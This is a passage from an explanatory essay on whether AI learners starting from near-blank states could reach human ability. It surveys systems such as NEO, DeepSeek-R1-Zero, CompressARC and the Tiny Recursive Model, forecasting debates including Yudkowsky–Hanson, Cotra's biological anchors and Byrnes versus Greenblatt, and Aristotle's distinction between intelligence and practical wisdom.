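1. It turns the first picture into a list of numbers.
2. It picks one operation from a small set of symbols that have no meaning at first.
3. A second part of the network changes the list according to that symbol.
4. NEO repeats steps 2 and 3 a few times and then turns the list back into a picture.
5. Training adjusts the network to make this picture match the second observation.

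Because the same few symbols have to account for every pair, they come to represent reusable operations such as "up" and "left". A sequence like "up, up, left" is then a hypothesis about what happened, which the researchers test by applying it to a new starting picture that underwent the same hidden sequence.

NEO trained on sequences of up to three moves, which included only a third of the possible combinations. It still transferred its theory correctly in 93 per cent of cases with unseen combinations, and in 85 per cent with longer sequences of up to eight moves. Networks that compressed the whole change into a single code scored zero on both.

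In an arithmetic version, NEO had to explain how one number had become another through multiplication by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Getting from 73 to 273,750 takes six multiplications, twice as many as in any training example. On problems of this length, NEO's first guess was right only 2 to 4 per cent of the time. When it generated 1,024 candidate theories and chose among them by majority vote, it succeeded 52 to 71 per cent of the time. So it had learned the operations but needed search to combine them, much as AlphaGo Zero needed search to play at full strength.

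Besides a learning rule, NEO's designers built in the assumption that every change consists of a short series of discrete steps, and they started with parts already trained to turn pictures into numbers and back. They also had to set the preference for short explanations carefully, because one that is too strong can evidently do as much harm as one that is too weak. When they raised the penalty for each extra step to 20 per cent, transfer to unseen combinations fell from 98 per cent to 16 per cent, because the network stored whole combinations as single operations.

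The same group then made a harder test. *BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses coloured shapes on a 15 × 15 grid, and each hidden step both selects an object and changes it. The test has eight levels with increasingly long sequences. A learner gets 250,000 observations at each level and must then solve 80 per cent of new tasks to advance. If it can do that before training, it skips the level's observations.

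None of the seven methods that Baek and colleagues compared got past the second level. NEO reached that level only when the picture contained a single object. When it contained several, NEO often made the right change to the wrong object. Large language models were not trained on the observations and were given only the two to five examples that came with each task. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model, solved 51 to 64 per cent of the first level's tasks, which was not enough to pass.

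A program that started with the true operations, and only had to choose and combine them, passed all eight levels in the simplest version of the test. Discovering the basic operations therefore seems to be a large part of the problem, at least when there is one object. This gives some support to Marcus, who expects learners to need innate formats for representing things. But the benchmark is new and its world is very small, so the failures may not last long.

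### Reasoning without worked solutions

In January 2025 DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that had learned to work through mathematics and programming problems without seeing demonstrations at that stage of its training. It practised in the following way:

1. The model receives a problem and writes a group of different attempts.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the code on a set of tests.
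3. Each attempt gets a score based on how much better or worse it did than the group's average.
4. The training procedure makes everything in the better attempts more likely and everything in the worse ones less likely.

For example, if 4 out of 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Although nobody rewarded the model for any particular way of reasoning, its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and go back over apparent mistakes. Its accuracy on a single attempt at a demanding American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

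People still had to supply the problems and the correct answers. Absolute Zero, a method that researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere published in May 2025, removes that need by having a single model both set the problems and solve them. Each problem consists of a short program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. For example, given the input 3, 1 and a program that doubles each number in a list and sorts the results, the model has to work out that the output is 2, 6. In other problems it has to find an input that produces a given output, or write the program. A computer checks each answer by running the code.

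The model earns a reward for setting problems of the right difficulty. A problem it solves in one attempt out of eight earns 1 − 1/8, or 0.875, while a problem it always or never solves earns nothing. The model therefore keeps setting itself problems it can only just solve, which required a separate procedure in XLand. A small model trained this way gained about ten points on average across tests of mathematics and programming.

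Neither system had a near-blank start. DeepSeek-R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3, which had already been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Absolute Zero began with one of Alibaba's pretrained Qwen models. "Zero" means only that the last stage of training used no human examples. The pretraining text includes a great deal of mathematics and code, with worked solutions.

The method also needs the pretraining. If all 16 attempts at a problem are wrong, each is exactly average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing. A network with random weights would produce gibberish every time and never improve. AlphaGo Zero did not have this problem because every game of Go has a winner, even when both players move at random.

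### Whether the training adds ability

This kind of training may teach a model nothing new and only make it more reliable at what it could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) tests this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. It measures pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model with a chance *p* of solving a problem on each attempt has a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* of solving it at least once.

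A made-up example with two problems shows how the result can depend on *k*. Before training, a model solves each problem in 2 per cent of attempts. After training, it solves problem A in 80 per cent of attempts but never solves problem B.

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 99% |
| After training | 40% | 50% |

The trained model looks twenty times better than the original with one attempt, but much worse with 256. Yue and colleagues found a less extreme version of this pattern across several families of models and several tests. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models caught up and often overtook them with many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the original models already had all the trained models' ways of reasoning, and that training had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

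A high score over hundreds of attempts can be partly luck. In the American competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the original models' solutions to hard problems and found at least one properly reasoned solution to most of those problems, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole result.

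"Already present" is harder to define. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. If that counted as already having the ability, AlphaGo Zero would have learned nothing either, because its random starting network would eventually have produced a brilliant game. The finding is interesting because a few hundred attempts were enough.

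Later work suggests that the limit can move. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual on a wide variety of tasks. They reported that it then solved some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes another method, in which a teacher guides the model on problems it can barely solve, or can't solve, even in many attempts. Reinforcement learning then consolidates what the model learned. This raised scores for both one attempt and 256 attempts, in models from three families. But the new ways of reasoning came from the teacher, so the result is weak evidence that a model could find them by itself.

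The dispute matters less for near-blank starts than for the future of language models, because in either case pretraining raises the chance of success by a far larger factor than reinforcement learning does. As a rough calculation, suppose a solution is 100 tokens long and the vocabulary has about 130,000 tokens, or 17 bits per token. A random network's chance of writing one particular solution is then 2^−1700. Even if 2^700 different texts would count as correct, its chance of success is only 2^−1000. Pretraining doubles that chance about 994 times, to perhaps 2 per cent (about 2^−6), and reinforcement learning raises it to 80 per cent with about five more doublings.

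### Small networks that see only puzzles

Two small systems reason to some extent without any pretraining on text. Both solve puzzles from the ARC collection, in which the solver must work out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another.

CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu presented in 2025, has only 76,000 adjustable numbers, called weights. It starts with random weights for each puzzle and learns from that puzzle alone, in about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card. It uses a practical method related to Solomonoff's, searching for the shortest description of the whole puzzle, including the missing answer. It solved 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles and 35 per cent of an easier set.

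The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published later that year, has 7 million adjustable numbers in two layers. It makes a first attempt at an answer, then runs the same two layers repeatedly to improve it. It solved about 45 per cent of the puzzles in the first ARC collection and 8 per cent in the harder second one. At the time, it outscored many language models thousands of times its size, though the largest ones now score much higher.

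Both designers built in knowledge about grids. CompressARC treats a puzzle the same way if its grids are rotated or mirrored, its colours are swapped or its examples are reordered. It also has operations that carry information along rows, columns and diagonals. The Tiny Recursive Model learns similar facts from about a thousand altered copies of each training puzzle, then picks the most common of its answers to different versions of a puzzle. It also trains on hundreds of other puzzles that people invented.

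So a network can work out some abstract rules without reading a sentence, and its weights can fit into a file smaller than a photograph. This is direct evidence that some reasoning needs neither language nor a large store of knowledge. The evidence is narrow, because both networks can only handle problems presented as coloured grids. CompressARC also keeps nothing it learned from one puzzle to the next, so it doesn't improve with experience.

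### Evolution or other people's work

People who think language models are on the right track explain the data gap by comparing pretraining to evolution. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "crappy evolution" in a 2025 interview. He argued that engineers cannot repeat evolution, but that training on internet text is a practical substitute that gets a network to the point where it can start to learn from experience. On this view, as in Zador's argument about artificial networks, the 11 trillion words would supply what humans get from evolution as well as from childhood.

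This explains why a random network should need far more data than a baby, but pretraining supplies much more than evolution did, including what people learn from school and books. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up more than 800 times as much space as the human genome, and much of what they store is knowledge that no child is born with, such as the capital of France or a proof that there are infinitely many primes. In the same interview, Karpathy agreed that models memorize too much and said he would like to keep their ability to think and remove most of the facts. If someone managed that, the result would be a good test of his analogy.

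The computer scientist and psychologist Herbert Roitblat thinks even this gives the machine too much credit. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), he lists what people contribute to a language model: the training data, the number and types of layers, the training task, the measure of success, the problems and the prompt. He argues that the machine only adjusts its weights, so people have solved all the difficult parts of the problem and left the computer a simple calculation.

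Roitblat's main example of a difficult part is seeing a problem in the right way. In one puzzle, two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the question is whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A computer could try every arrangement, but someone with insight notices that each domino covers one black and one white square, while the two missing corners have the same colour, so it is impossible. He says current models can repeat such a solution if somebody has published it, but could not find one for a problem with no known answer.

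That prediction already looks too strong. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve programs, found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 grids of numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969 requires. But the case also illustrates what Roitblat means, because AlphaEvolve found the new method for a problem that people had chosen, and people had written the program that scored each attempt.

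Roitblat's list is less convincing as an objection to near-blank starts, because it mixes small contributions with enormous ones. The number of layers is a single setting, and Turing always expected someone to write the initial state. The training data are a far larger contribution, because a machine without them would have to rediscover what they contain. AlphaGo Zero did this for Go, but neither R1-Zero nor Absolute Zero has done it for mathematics. Roitblat is right about the data, and the analogy with evolution does not refute this part of his objection.

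### A proposal for learning after deployment

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, agree with much of Roitblat's diagnosis but think engineers can address the problem. They say that AI models learn essentially nothing once they are in use. If the world changes, experts have to collect and clean new data, choose a training method and build a new version, so in this sense the company does the learning and the model only receives the result.

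A toddler with a new toy chooses for herself how to learn about it. She may bang it on the floor to see what happens, watch another child play with it, or listen to her father explain it, and she switches whenever one of these stops being useful. Dupoux and colleagues propose a machine with three parts that would do the same. System A learns by observation, as a language model does in pretraining. System B learns by acting and seeing the results, as AlphaGo Zero did. System M controls which of the two learns, when, and from what.

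Each of the first two parts would make up for a weakness in the other. System A can learn from huge amounts of data, but it can't choose what to look at next, and it struggles to tell causes from coincidences. If it only watches, it may learn that umbrellas and wet streets go together, but not whether removing the umbrellas would keep the streets dry. System B could find out by experiment, but it needs a great many trials. A robot or an animated figure may have 200 to 300 joints and other movable parts, so random movements would almost never produce a step. System A could help by providing a simpler description of the world and a model that predicts what an action will do.

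The hardest part is getting the initial state right. Dupoux and colleagues suggest copying evolution with two nested loops. In the inner loop, a machine learns over its lifetime. In the outer loop, a program compares how well different machines did and adjusts System M and the starting points of Systems A and B for the next generation. If this worked, people would no longer have to design the prior, and the learner could start with little knowledge but be well prepared to learn.

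DiscoRL, which found its learning rule in a similar way, is a reason to take the idea seriously. The obvious difficulty is machine time, since every step of the outer loop requires running whole lifetimes. A million lives of one hour each would take a thousand machines about six weeks in a simulator. If each life had to last a year in the real world, the same machines would need a thousand years.

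## Forecasts of how fast a simple learner would reach human level, and how they fared

Before AlphaGo Zero or language models existed, people were already forecasting how quickly machines would learn what humans know, so their forecasts can now be checked against what happened. One of the most detailed arguments about speed is a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, which began on a blog in 2008 and continued on and off until 2013. They disagreed about whether a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, and the answer depended largely on what makes a mind powerful.

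### A few insights or a large stock of knowledge

Yudkowsky thought the power of a mind came from a few general insights. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and he attributed most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. He guessed that about ten insights separated the programs of the day from superhuman ones, and that perhaps only one or two of them mattered much. He also thought the hardware already existed, roughly estimating that a desktop computer from 2008, or even from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. A team that found the missing insights could therefore start its machine at once, and the machine could then improve its own program. Yudkowsky expected it to get far ahead of everyone else within weeks or hours.

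Hanson thought the power lay mostly in content, meaning the knowledge, tools and habits that people have accumulated. If a few people with improved brains were left in a forest, cut off from everyone else, he expected ordinary society to outcompete them because of everything it has built up since people first had language. He thought large insights were rare and most tools needed thousands of small improvements, which a big community makes over a long time. He agreed that an economy with intelligent machines would grow much faster than today's, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together because firms would copy and trade one another's improvements.

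If Yudkowsky was right, a near-blank learner could quickly rediscover most human knowledge and then go beyond it. Hanson's view implies that the learner would have to either spend a very long time rebuilding that knowledge or get it from people, which everyone else's machines could also do.

### What each made of AlphaGo Zero

*AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* counted AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games in 2017, as evidence for Yudkowsky's side. The program used none of the centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result, with a simpler design than its predecessor's. In about two years, Go programs had also gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far surpassing all of them, without any program improving itself. Yudkowsky admitted he had lost money betting against such fast progress, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

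He accepted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI. But he thought people on Hanson's side now needed an extra assumption, that the outside world is full of facts that even a very fast machine would take a long time to learn. He asked them to state this assumption in writing so everyone could watch for evidence against it.

Hanson replied that programmers already had many simple, general methods that beat people at narrow tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He had claimed only that simple tools alone would not be enough, because most real problems need complicated combinations of them, not that every simple tool had been found. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress. He thought the best evidence would be how complex the most broadly capable systems turned out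 to be.

Hanson was right that one game couldn't settle an argument about breadth. But within a few years, large language models provided the kind of evidence he had asked for.

### Grading the debate

About fifteen years after the debate began, one reader went through its 700 pages and graded the predictions. For each disagreement, the reader asked which man's followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

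Yudkowsky was clearly more accurate than Hanson about Cyc, a project to build an AI by entering millions of facts by hand. Hanson had thought it promising, and Yudkowsky had called most of it bogus. Yudkowsky was also more accurate in expecting AI to arrive before anyone could scan a human brain and run it on a computer.

Hanson was right that designs would become more alike, so that an improvement to one system would help the others. Yudkowsky had expected improvements to help only the system they were made for. Most leading systems now use transformers, and a better transformer helps with speech and images as well as text. Hanson was also right about computing power, the most important point. The modern boom dates from 2012, when researchers used graphics processors to train a much larger network than before. For the next eight years, the computation used in the largest training runs doubled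 about every six months.

The reader left two disagreements open. The first was whether machines need human content. AlphaGo Zero did not need it, but the most general systems learn from a large part of everything people have written, which somewhat supports Hanson's view. The second was how many insights human-level AI would take, and neither man had stated his position clearly enough for it to be scored. Overall, Hanson came out slightly ahead.

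Other readers disputed the grades. Some pointed out that developers mostly train each new model from scratch and discard the old one, which fits Yudkowsky's doubts about sharing. One thought Hanson should win the question of human content outright, because nearly all useful systems imitate people. Another argued that someone who admired Cyc would never have expected a single general method to learn so much from raw text. Readers also disagreed about computing power. By 2023 a laptop could run a modest language model but couldn't have trained it, and Yudkowsky's estimate for a desktop was about running a mind.

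Many of these disputes arise because language models fit part of each position. A general learning method did beat hand-built knowledge, as Yudkowsky expected, but it needed human content and enormous computers, as Hanson expected. Neither man clearly predicted that combination, so the debate is weak evidence that either of them can predict what comes next.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a forecast of when AI could transform the economy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI, then how soon anyone could afford that much. Nobody knew how much computation was needed, so she averaged over several guesses based on biology, which she called anchors.

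The lowest anchor is a human lifetime. If the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and a person takes about 10^9 seconds (32 years) to grow up and become skilled, the total is 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP. The figure for the brain is very uncertain, and serious estimates of it differ by a factor of thousands.

The highest anchor, evolution, is the total computation in the nervous systems of all the animals that lived during the evolution of humans, on the theory that engineers might have to repeat the whole search. Nearly all these animals were tiny worms. About 10^21 of them were alive at any time, each performing 10^4 FLOP per second, so the total over 10^16 seconds is 10^41 FLOP. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives 10^45. Either total is far more than any computer anyone can build could perform.

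The anchors in between assume a network about as powerful as a brain, trained with methods like today's. Their estimates of training compute depend heavily on how long the machine must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. Suppose, for illustration, that the network uses 10^15 FLOP for each second of experience and needs 10^13 examples. Training takes 10^28 FLOP if each example lasts one second, and about 6 × 10^33 if each lasts a week.

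The table compares the two extremes with real training runs. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated the figures for GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 4, because the companies have not published their own.

| | Total FLOP | Compared with a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 10^23 | a tenth |
| Human lifetime | 10^24 | 1 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10^25 | 20 times |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | 500 times |
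| Evolution | about 10^41 | 10^17 times |

Training runs had passed the lifetime figure by 2023, yet GPT-4 could not do most of what an adult does for a living. One explanation is that the lifetime figure is too low because it leaves out evolution's search for a good way to learn. Cotra gave this anchor little weight for that sort of reason. Another explanation is that this much computation was enough, but developers used the wrong learning method. The table can't distinguish between these explanations because it counts operations but doesn't measure how well a system uses them.

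A shortage of computation no longer explains why nobody has built a machine that learns like a child. In 2025, 3 × 10^23 FLOP cost roughly $200,000, so many laboratories can afford to test new methods with nearly a human lifetime's worth of computation. This gives some support to people who expect a discovery soon, though researchers still need a good idea to test.

### What the anchors got right and wrong

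Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, but by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective regards the original date as no longer plausible, and reports that most current estimates fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The machine she forecast doesn't exist yet, so the retrospective mainly compares an old forecast with newer ones, which could also be wrong.

The inputs are easier to check. Cotra predicted fairly accurately how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. She also assumed that progress would follow computation smoothly, which it mostly has. Her large mistake was to underestimate algorithmic progress, the rate at which researchers reduce the computation needed for a given result. She expected about 30 per cent a year, but according to the later data that Astral Codex Ten uses, it was about 200 per cent, a threefold gain every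 year.

She had said that she had studied this part least. Her main source was a paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a network from 2012 had halved every 16 months. That is a gain of 68 per cent a year, but she assumed a lower rate because she thought a broad task would be harder to improve on than a narrow test. Astral Codex Ten points out that the paper used an old, fairly easy test, and that measured progress is much faster on difficult tasks.

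Cotra's numbers, and those in Tom Davidson's later version of the model, implied that the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year. Over five years, the first rate multiplies computation by about 600 and the second by about 140,000. Davidson's model originally gave a median date of 2043. When John Crox put the newer rates into it, the date moved to 2030.

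One critic doubts that a better estimate of algorithmic progress would have corrected the forecast in 2020. The critic suggests that if the estimate had been higher, social pressure might have led to changes elsewhere in the model so that the final date still sounded reasonable. Nobody can test this now, but it is a reasonable concern about any model with so many adjustable guesses.

It also isn't clear what produced the threefold yearly gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. They trained small models with and without the main inventions of those years and could account for less than a tenfold gain. From other research, they estimated that the remaining inventions added less than another tenfold. Together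 these explain less than a hundredfold gain, leaving a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

Steve Byrnes offers an explanation in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Some inventions help large models much more than small ones. Suppose transformers were 5 times as efficient as the older networks at the scale of 2018 and 50 times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Someone comparing the two years would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even if nobody had invented anything in between. Byrnes thinks this is largely what happened, and that improvements to the core learning method since the transformer have been only about 30 per cent a year.

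That is also Cotra's number. If Byrnes is right, she estimated the rate of new ideas quite well but didn't foresee how much more an existing idea would yield on bigger computers. He says he is no expert on training language models and wrote the analysis quickly. His 30 per cent excludes better training data, which he treats separately and thinks has almost certainly helped. Still, Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are a good reason not to treat "algorithmic progress" as a steady series of discoveries.

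### A sudden jump from a new method

Byrnes cares about this history because he forecasts that a brain-like learning method could go from seeming irrelevant to far outperforming people within two years. Such a jump would be unlikely if inventions always came as a long series of small gains.

He thinks a machine using the new method could start from random weights and learn to found and run a large company with a thousandth of the computation that went into the language models of 2022. He uses GPT-4 as the comparison, which makes this 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a fiftieth of the lifetime figure. In *Foom & Doom 1* he says that training on a single consumer graphics processor might take many months. His usual figure of a couple of weeks is for training on something like ten Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, so ten would do about 10^22 in two weeks, which roughly agrees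 with his estimate of the computation required.

The AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote the most detailed reply. He expects an inefficient version of the new method to come first. It might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, although it would already be better than people at some tasks. A company with a huge data centre could train it more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. The inefficient version would be useful straight away, for instance by doing much of the work of AI research, so the world would have some warning.

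Greenblatt also used the history of game programs. Chess and Go programs both took many years to go from decent human player to champion. From DeepMind's results, he estimated that self-play needs 30 to 300 times more computation to go from a skilled player to one far above any human, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations. He expects general AI to improve more slowly, by about 1.2 standard deviations on the human scale for each tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, the same gain would take nearly 40,000 times more computation.

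How much this slows things down depends on how many chips are needed at the start. If ten chips are enough to produce a skilled learner, 300 times as many is 3,000 chips, which a large company could assign the same day. But 40,000 times as many is 400,000 chips, which few organisations could get quickly. Byrnes's forecast of a sudden jump therefore depends largely on his low estimate of computation, which he bases mainly on his own view of what the brain computes.

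Another commenter argued from evolution, which works in small steps and keeps only changes that help. If the brain's method consists of, say, twenty innovations, each must have been useful when it appeared, so a machine with only some of them should be useful too. Someone else replied that engineers might not copy the parts in the order they evolved, just as a person rebuilding a modern steam engine piece by piece may find that nothing moves until the last piece is in place.

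Byrnes answered that half-finished versions may well work, but they won't do anything impressive that language models can't already do, so hardly anyone will pay attention. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the claim less dramatic. Progress could be gradual for years and seem sudden only because language models had set such a high standard. Researchers working on the method would probably anticipate its success, even if the public did not.

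He also doubts that engineers could make the new method useful early by adding imitation. He thinks that if a device in Alice's head made her repeat whatever she had heard Bob say in a similar situation, it would hinder her understanding, because she would repeat things when she ought to ask what Bob meant. Greenblatt replied that people clearly do learn by imitating, and that engineers only need to find some way to use human examples. Greenblatt's argument seems stronger, since AlphaGo and Dreamer 4 both began with human examples.

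### After the coding agents

By early 2026, programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code could carry out software tasks that would have taken an engineer hours or days. Asked about this by the podcast host Liron, Byrnes said that he had never made a firm prediction but supposed he would have been surprised. He had also stopped saying that language models would "plateau". He now says that they will keep improving, as chess programs still do at chess, but will never match people in some respects.

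The main one is building new ideas on top of other new ideas. Byrnes imagines millions of language models in a sealed box for thousands of years, with a simulated world to explore but no new training data. He doubts that they would create science and technology from almost nothing, as humans did. A model keeps what it learns during use in its context, the limited text it can consider at once, while most of its knowledge is in its weights. He thinks a model might invent a new mathematical concept but could not absorb it, work with it for months and develop a field from it.

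Nobody can run the sealed-box experiment, so this version of Byrnes's view is harder to refute than a prediction of a plateau would have been. He did give a smaller example that people could test with each new model. He guessed that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, Claude Code would use it less well than he could. A clear success by a model would count against him. Liron suggested that a company could work around the problem by having the model write notes and retraining it every few days. Byrnes thinks language models can't learn in this open-ended way, though he hasn't proved it.

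The progress of coding agents did not change his forecast of a jump. He still expected the next kind of AI to go from almost unknown to radically superhuman in a year or two, or less. He had never based the forecast on language models, so keeping it was consistent, but their progress also can't do much to confirm or refute it.

### A fast learner that is not yet an expert

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a similar learner in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He compares it to a brilliant, eager fifteen-year-old who knows very little but could become a programmer or a doctor. It would learn much of its work by trial and error after its release. He expects a system that learns as well as a human, and can therefore go on to surpass humans, in 5 to 20 years, or between about 2030 and 2045.

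Sutskever thinks current models lack this ability because they generalise dramatically worse than people do. To explain why they still score well on tests, he describes two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He says current models are like the first student, only more so.

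Sutskever concludes that people have a better way of learning in general, because they learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He accepts that evolution explains why people learn quickly in sight and movement, which animals have needed for hundreds of millions of years. His argument resembles Byrnes's argument from quantum mechanics and is similarly persuasive. The success of models trained on enormous amounts of text doesn't refute it, because the claim is about how much experience a learner needs.

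Sutskever's picture also suggests a different course of events from Byrnes's. A company could put many copies of the learner into different jobs and then combine what they had learned. The combined learner might know how to do every job in the economy, even if no copy improved its own learning method. Growth could be very fast, but much of the learning would happen in public and at the speed of real work.

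Sutskever said little about how his company plans to build such a learner, and he has an interest in convincing people that a new approach is needed. His range of dates is an expert's guess, with no model behind it that others could check.

### Two readings of the record

Language models are the only broad test so far of how quickly a learner that starts with random weights can approach human abilities. The learning rule is short and each large training run takes months, but the field took eight years to get from the first such models, in 2018, to the coding agents of 2026. In that time developers used far more computation, collected more and better text, and later added training by trial and error.

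Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. It fitted different curves to each measure and tested how well they predicted data not used in the fitting. The report attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. This training was added to existing models and did not suddenly make them superhuman.

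People who expect gradual progress think a simple idea normally becomes powerful only after years of engineering, and that its early versions are useful enough for everyone to notice. They think a brain-like method would probably develop the same way, especially if companies combined it with language models.

Byrnes interprets the same record differently. He argues that language models improved as fast as their data and computing power grew, because they learn by imitating people and need huge amounts of both. A learner that didn't need so much would not have to wait for new data centres, and researchers could try a new version every few weeks. He also thinks one invention, the transformer, accounts for most of the improvement in learning methods. He adds that large language models barely existed five years before GPT-4.

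One of Byrnes's examples is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, on a set of tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. He roughly estimates that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, tuning the software to the hardware 2.5, and better data 8. If this is about right, better learning methods, which Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing about, would have cut the cost only fivefold by themselves, while the other three factors together would have cut it 120-fold.

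The gradual reading has more evidence, because it describes what happened in the one broad case and also fits the years that game programs took. But the learners in that case had a human record to copy, so it is weak evidence about a learner without one. AlphaGo Zero had no such record and went from beginner to champion in days. However, it had a perfect simulator and built on decades of research on Go programs, so its success is much better evidence that training can be fast than that the method can be discovered quickly.

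### Dates and definitions

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by decades, partly because they are about different things. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, while a group of forecasters with strong track records gave 2047. The institute said that recent test results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

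Forecasts made by July 2026 on Metaculus, a forecasting site where anyone can take part, gave much earlier dates. About 1,800 forecasters gave a median of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", meaning a single system that can pass a typed imitation game and a few other tests, including an old video game. A stricter question, with a median of October 2032, also requires the system to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. A machine could pass all of these demanding tests and still be a worse lawyer or engineer than a good human. The difference in definition probably explains much of the gap between 2032 and 2050.

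These questions cover any system, however it learned. A language model trained on trillions of words would count, as would Turing's child machine, so an early date is not a forecast that a near-blank learner will succeed. Byrnes's estimate of 5 to 25 years and Sutskever's of 5 to 20 are more relevant to near-blank learners, but each is one person's estimate. Sutskever's learner might also begin with everything on the internet, since he requires only that it learn new things as well as a person does.

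## How intelligence and wisdom differ in people

Sutskever's brilliant fifteen-year-old could learn to be a programmer or a doctor, but few families would ask one whether to sell their house. Aristotle made a similar distinction in the fourth century BC, in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He observed that young people become good at geometry and mathematics but do not seem to have practical wisdom, the ability to judge well how to act.

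### Aristotle's argument about the young

The argument goes like this:

1. Practical wisdom guides action, and every action takes place in a particular situation.
2. So a wise person must know particulars as well as general truths.
3. People get to know particulars through experience, and experience takes a long time.
4. So young people lack practical wisdom, however clever they are.

Geometry deals with abstractions, so a student can follow the proof that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees without having seen many triangles. In practical matters, though, general knowledge can be useless by itself. Aristotle gives the example of someone who knows that white meat is healthy but not which meats are white. A person who knows only that chicken is healthy is more likely to make somebody well.

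This argument is the oldest reason to doubt that anyone can become wise quickly, and it depends mostly on step 3. A cook can learn from a neighbour that chicken is healthy, so some knowledge of particulars comes from other people's experience. The time required also varies. A nurse on a busy ward may see more families face a death in one year than most people see in a lifetime. The argument is therefore strongest for things that come up rarely and are hard to explain.

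Aristotle thought wisdom requires good aims as well as experience, and that people acquire good aims through good habits. He called someone skilled at reaching bad aims merely clever. The bookkeeper who broke her firm's promise to the haulier may have lacked experience, good aims or both.

### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

The twentieth-century psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has gained through learning. This distinction partly resembles Aristotle's. Cattell thought people use fluid intelligence to acquire crystallized intelligence. Fluid ability begins to decline fairly early in adulthood, while vocabulary holds up well into old age. Researchers still use the distinction to design ability tests for people and, more recently, for AI systems.

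*The Psychometric Location of Wisdom-Related Performance* (Staudinger, Lopez and Baltes, 1997) used typical tests of fluid and crystallized intelligence. In the fluid tests, people completed visual patterns and replaced digits with symbols as fast as they could for 90 seconds. In the crystallized tests, they defined words and answered everyday questions, such as what a funnel is and which number to call in an emergency.

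Crystallized intelligence can resemble wisdom in that it comes from experience and lasts, but psychologists measure it with questions that have agreed answers. A solicitor may know every rule of inheritance law and still advise a client to sue her sister over a clock. A vocabulary test doesn't measure whether he can see which of the facts he knows matter, suspects that he might be wrong, or cares what happens to the sisters.

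### The Berlin problems

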